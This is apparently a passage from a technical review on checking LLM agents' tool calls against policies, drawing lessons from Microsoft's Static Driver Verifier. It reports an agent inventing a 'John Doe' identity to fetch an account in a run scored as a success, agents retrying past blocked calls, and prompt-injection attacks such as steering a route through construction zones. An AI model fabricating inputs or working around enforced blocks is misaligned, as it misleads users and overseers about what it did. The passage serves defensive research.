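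Most violations in GPT-OSS-20B's retail runs involved invented details. In one run, the user was reluctant to give identifying information, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the zip code 12345. The tool found an account, and the run counted as a success. Sah and colleagues propose a coded check that every identifier in a tool call has appeared earlier in the session. The check would add one predicate about where a value came from, but they have not tested it.

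Dantas and colleagues give this study's main finding their lowest certainty rating because nobody has replicated it. The study's two language models are also far weaker than current ones, and stronger agents may recover better. With Gemini 3.8 Flash on Toolathlon, the agent got past 84% of Sapien's blocks within one retry. On AgentDojo, however, the four models together followed only 17 of 54 blocked calls with an allowed one, because the task usually required the blocked action.

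### The Static Driver Verifier's record

Microsoft's Static Driver Verifier shows how far a model checker can reduce false alarms under good conditions. Ball and colleagues compared two versions on test suites for an older driver interface, WDM, and a newer, simpler one, KMDF:

| Interface and version | False alarms among reported defects | Checks without a useful result |
|---|---|---|
| WDM, version 1.6 | 31 of 157 (19.7%) | 6% |
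| WDM, version 2.0 with the old engine | 51 of 564 (9.0%) | 2.1% |
| WDM, version 2.0 with the new engine | 2 of 512 (0.4%) | 3.3% |
| KMDF, version 1.6 | 75 of 300 (25%) | 1% |
| KMDF, version 2.0 with either engine | 0 of 271 | 0.04% |

The paper's best-known result is a fall in WDM false alarms from 25.7% to under 4%. These figures match the sums of the two columns, but one is a share of reported defects and the other is a share of all checks. For KMDF, the old engine did equally well with the better rules and operating system stubs, so the improvement came mainly from those.

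A tool that raises few false alarms can also miss violations. The old engine sometimes left out transitions that a driver could make, which led to false proofs. With the new engine, 64 checks that had passed ran out of time or memory, and Ball and colleagues think the earlier passes were due to the missing transitions.

According to *A Decade of Software Model Checking with SLAM*, 90% of the defects reported on WDM drivers were real, compared with 99.6% in the test suites. The difference may be partly because the suites include drivers with deliberately planted defects, and a larger share of alarms are true when there are more real defects to find.

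Three conditions made this record possible, and agents meet them only in part:

- *A stable interface.* Thousands of drivers use the same operating system functions, so Microsoft could improve its rules and stubs over many years. An agent's developers control their own tools, but tools on other people's servers can change without notice.
- *A limited set of rules.* Version 2.0 had just over 200 rules, each depending on a few facts. An airline's refund policy is comparable. For a general-purpose agent, every task may bring its own rules, and Sapien spent an average of 148 seconds per Toolathlon task writing them.
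- *Readable code.* The harness meets this condition, but the language model does not. If the model may really propose any call, leaving it unconstrained adds no false alarms, so most of them come from what the abstraction omits about the harness and the tools.

Developers can improve these conditions. When the designers of Microsoft's newer driver interface found a rule hard to express, they tried to change the interface. An agent's developers can similarly replace a shell with narrow tools, whose effects are easier to constrain, as *Sapien* points out.

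### Which properties need more detail

A coarse model is enough when the harness can observe everything the requirement mentions. Such requirements include the order of named tool calls, limits on totals, human approval before a payment, and access to particular files or accounts. Each usually needs a few predicates, and developers can often trace a false alarm to a missing fact that the harness could store.

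Requirements about where data came from need more detail, because the abstract model has to keep a label for each value or file. The experiments with FORGE show how much worse a single label for the whole conversation works. Researchers have built monitors that keep these separate labels, but language models still lose them whenever they mix several sources in one answer, so the monitor has to assume the worst about that answer.

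More predicates of these kinds do not help much with requirements about content. The researchers who built Sapien examined the attacks that its policies would allow if an attacker controlled the agent completely. A tighter policy of the same kind could have stopped about 18% of these attacks on AgentDojo and 16% on Toolathlon. Most of that 18% would have required limits on what the agent may read, which could also break legitimate tasks. On both benchmarks, more than 80% of the attacks depended on the meaning of a message, a file or an instruction. In one Toolathlon task, the user wants a walking route across a campus saved in *route.txt*, and the attacker wants the route to pass through dangerous construction zones. Either way, the agent uses the right tool to write to the right file. A developer could add a map of the construction zones for this task, but nobody has a general way to supply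 the facts needed to tell a harmful document from a useful one.
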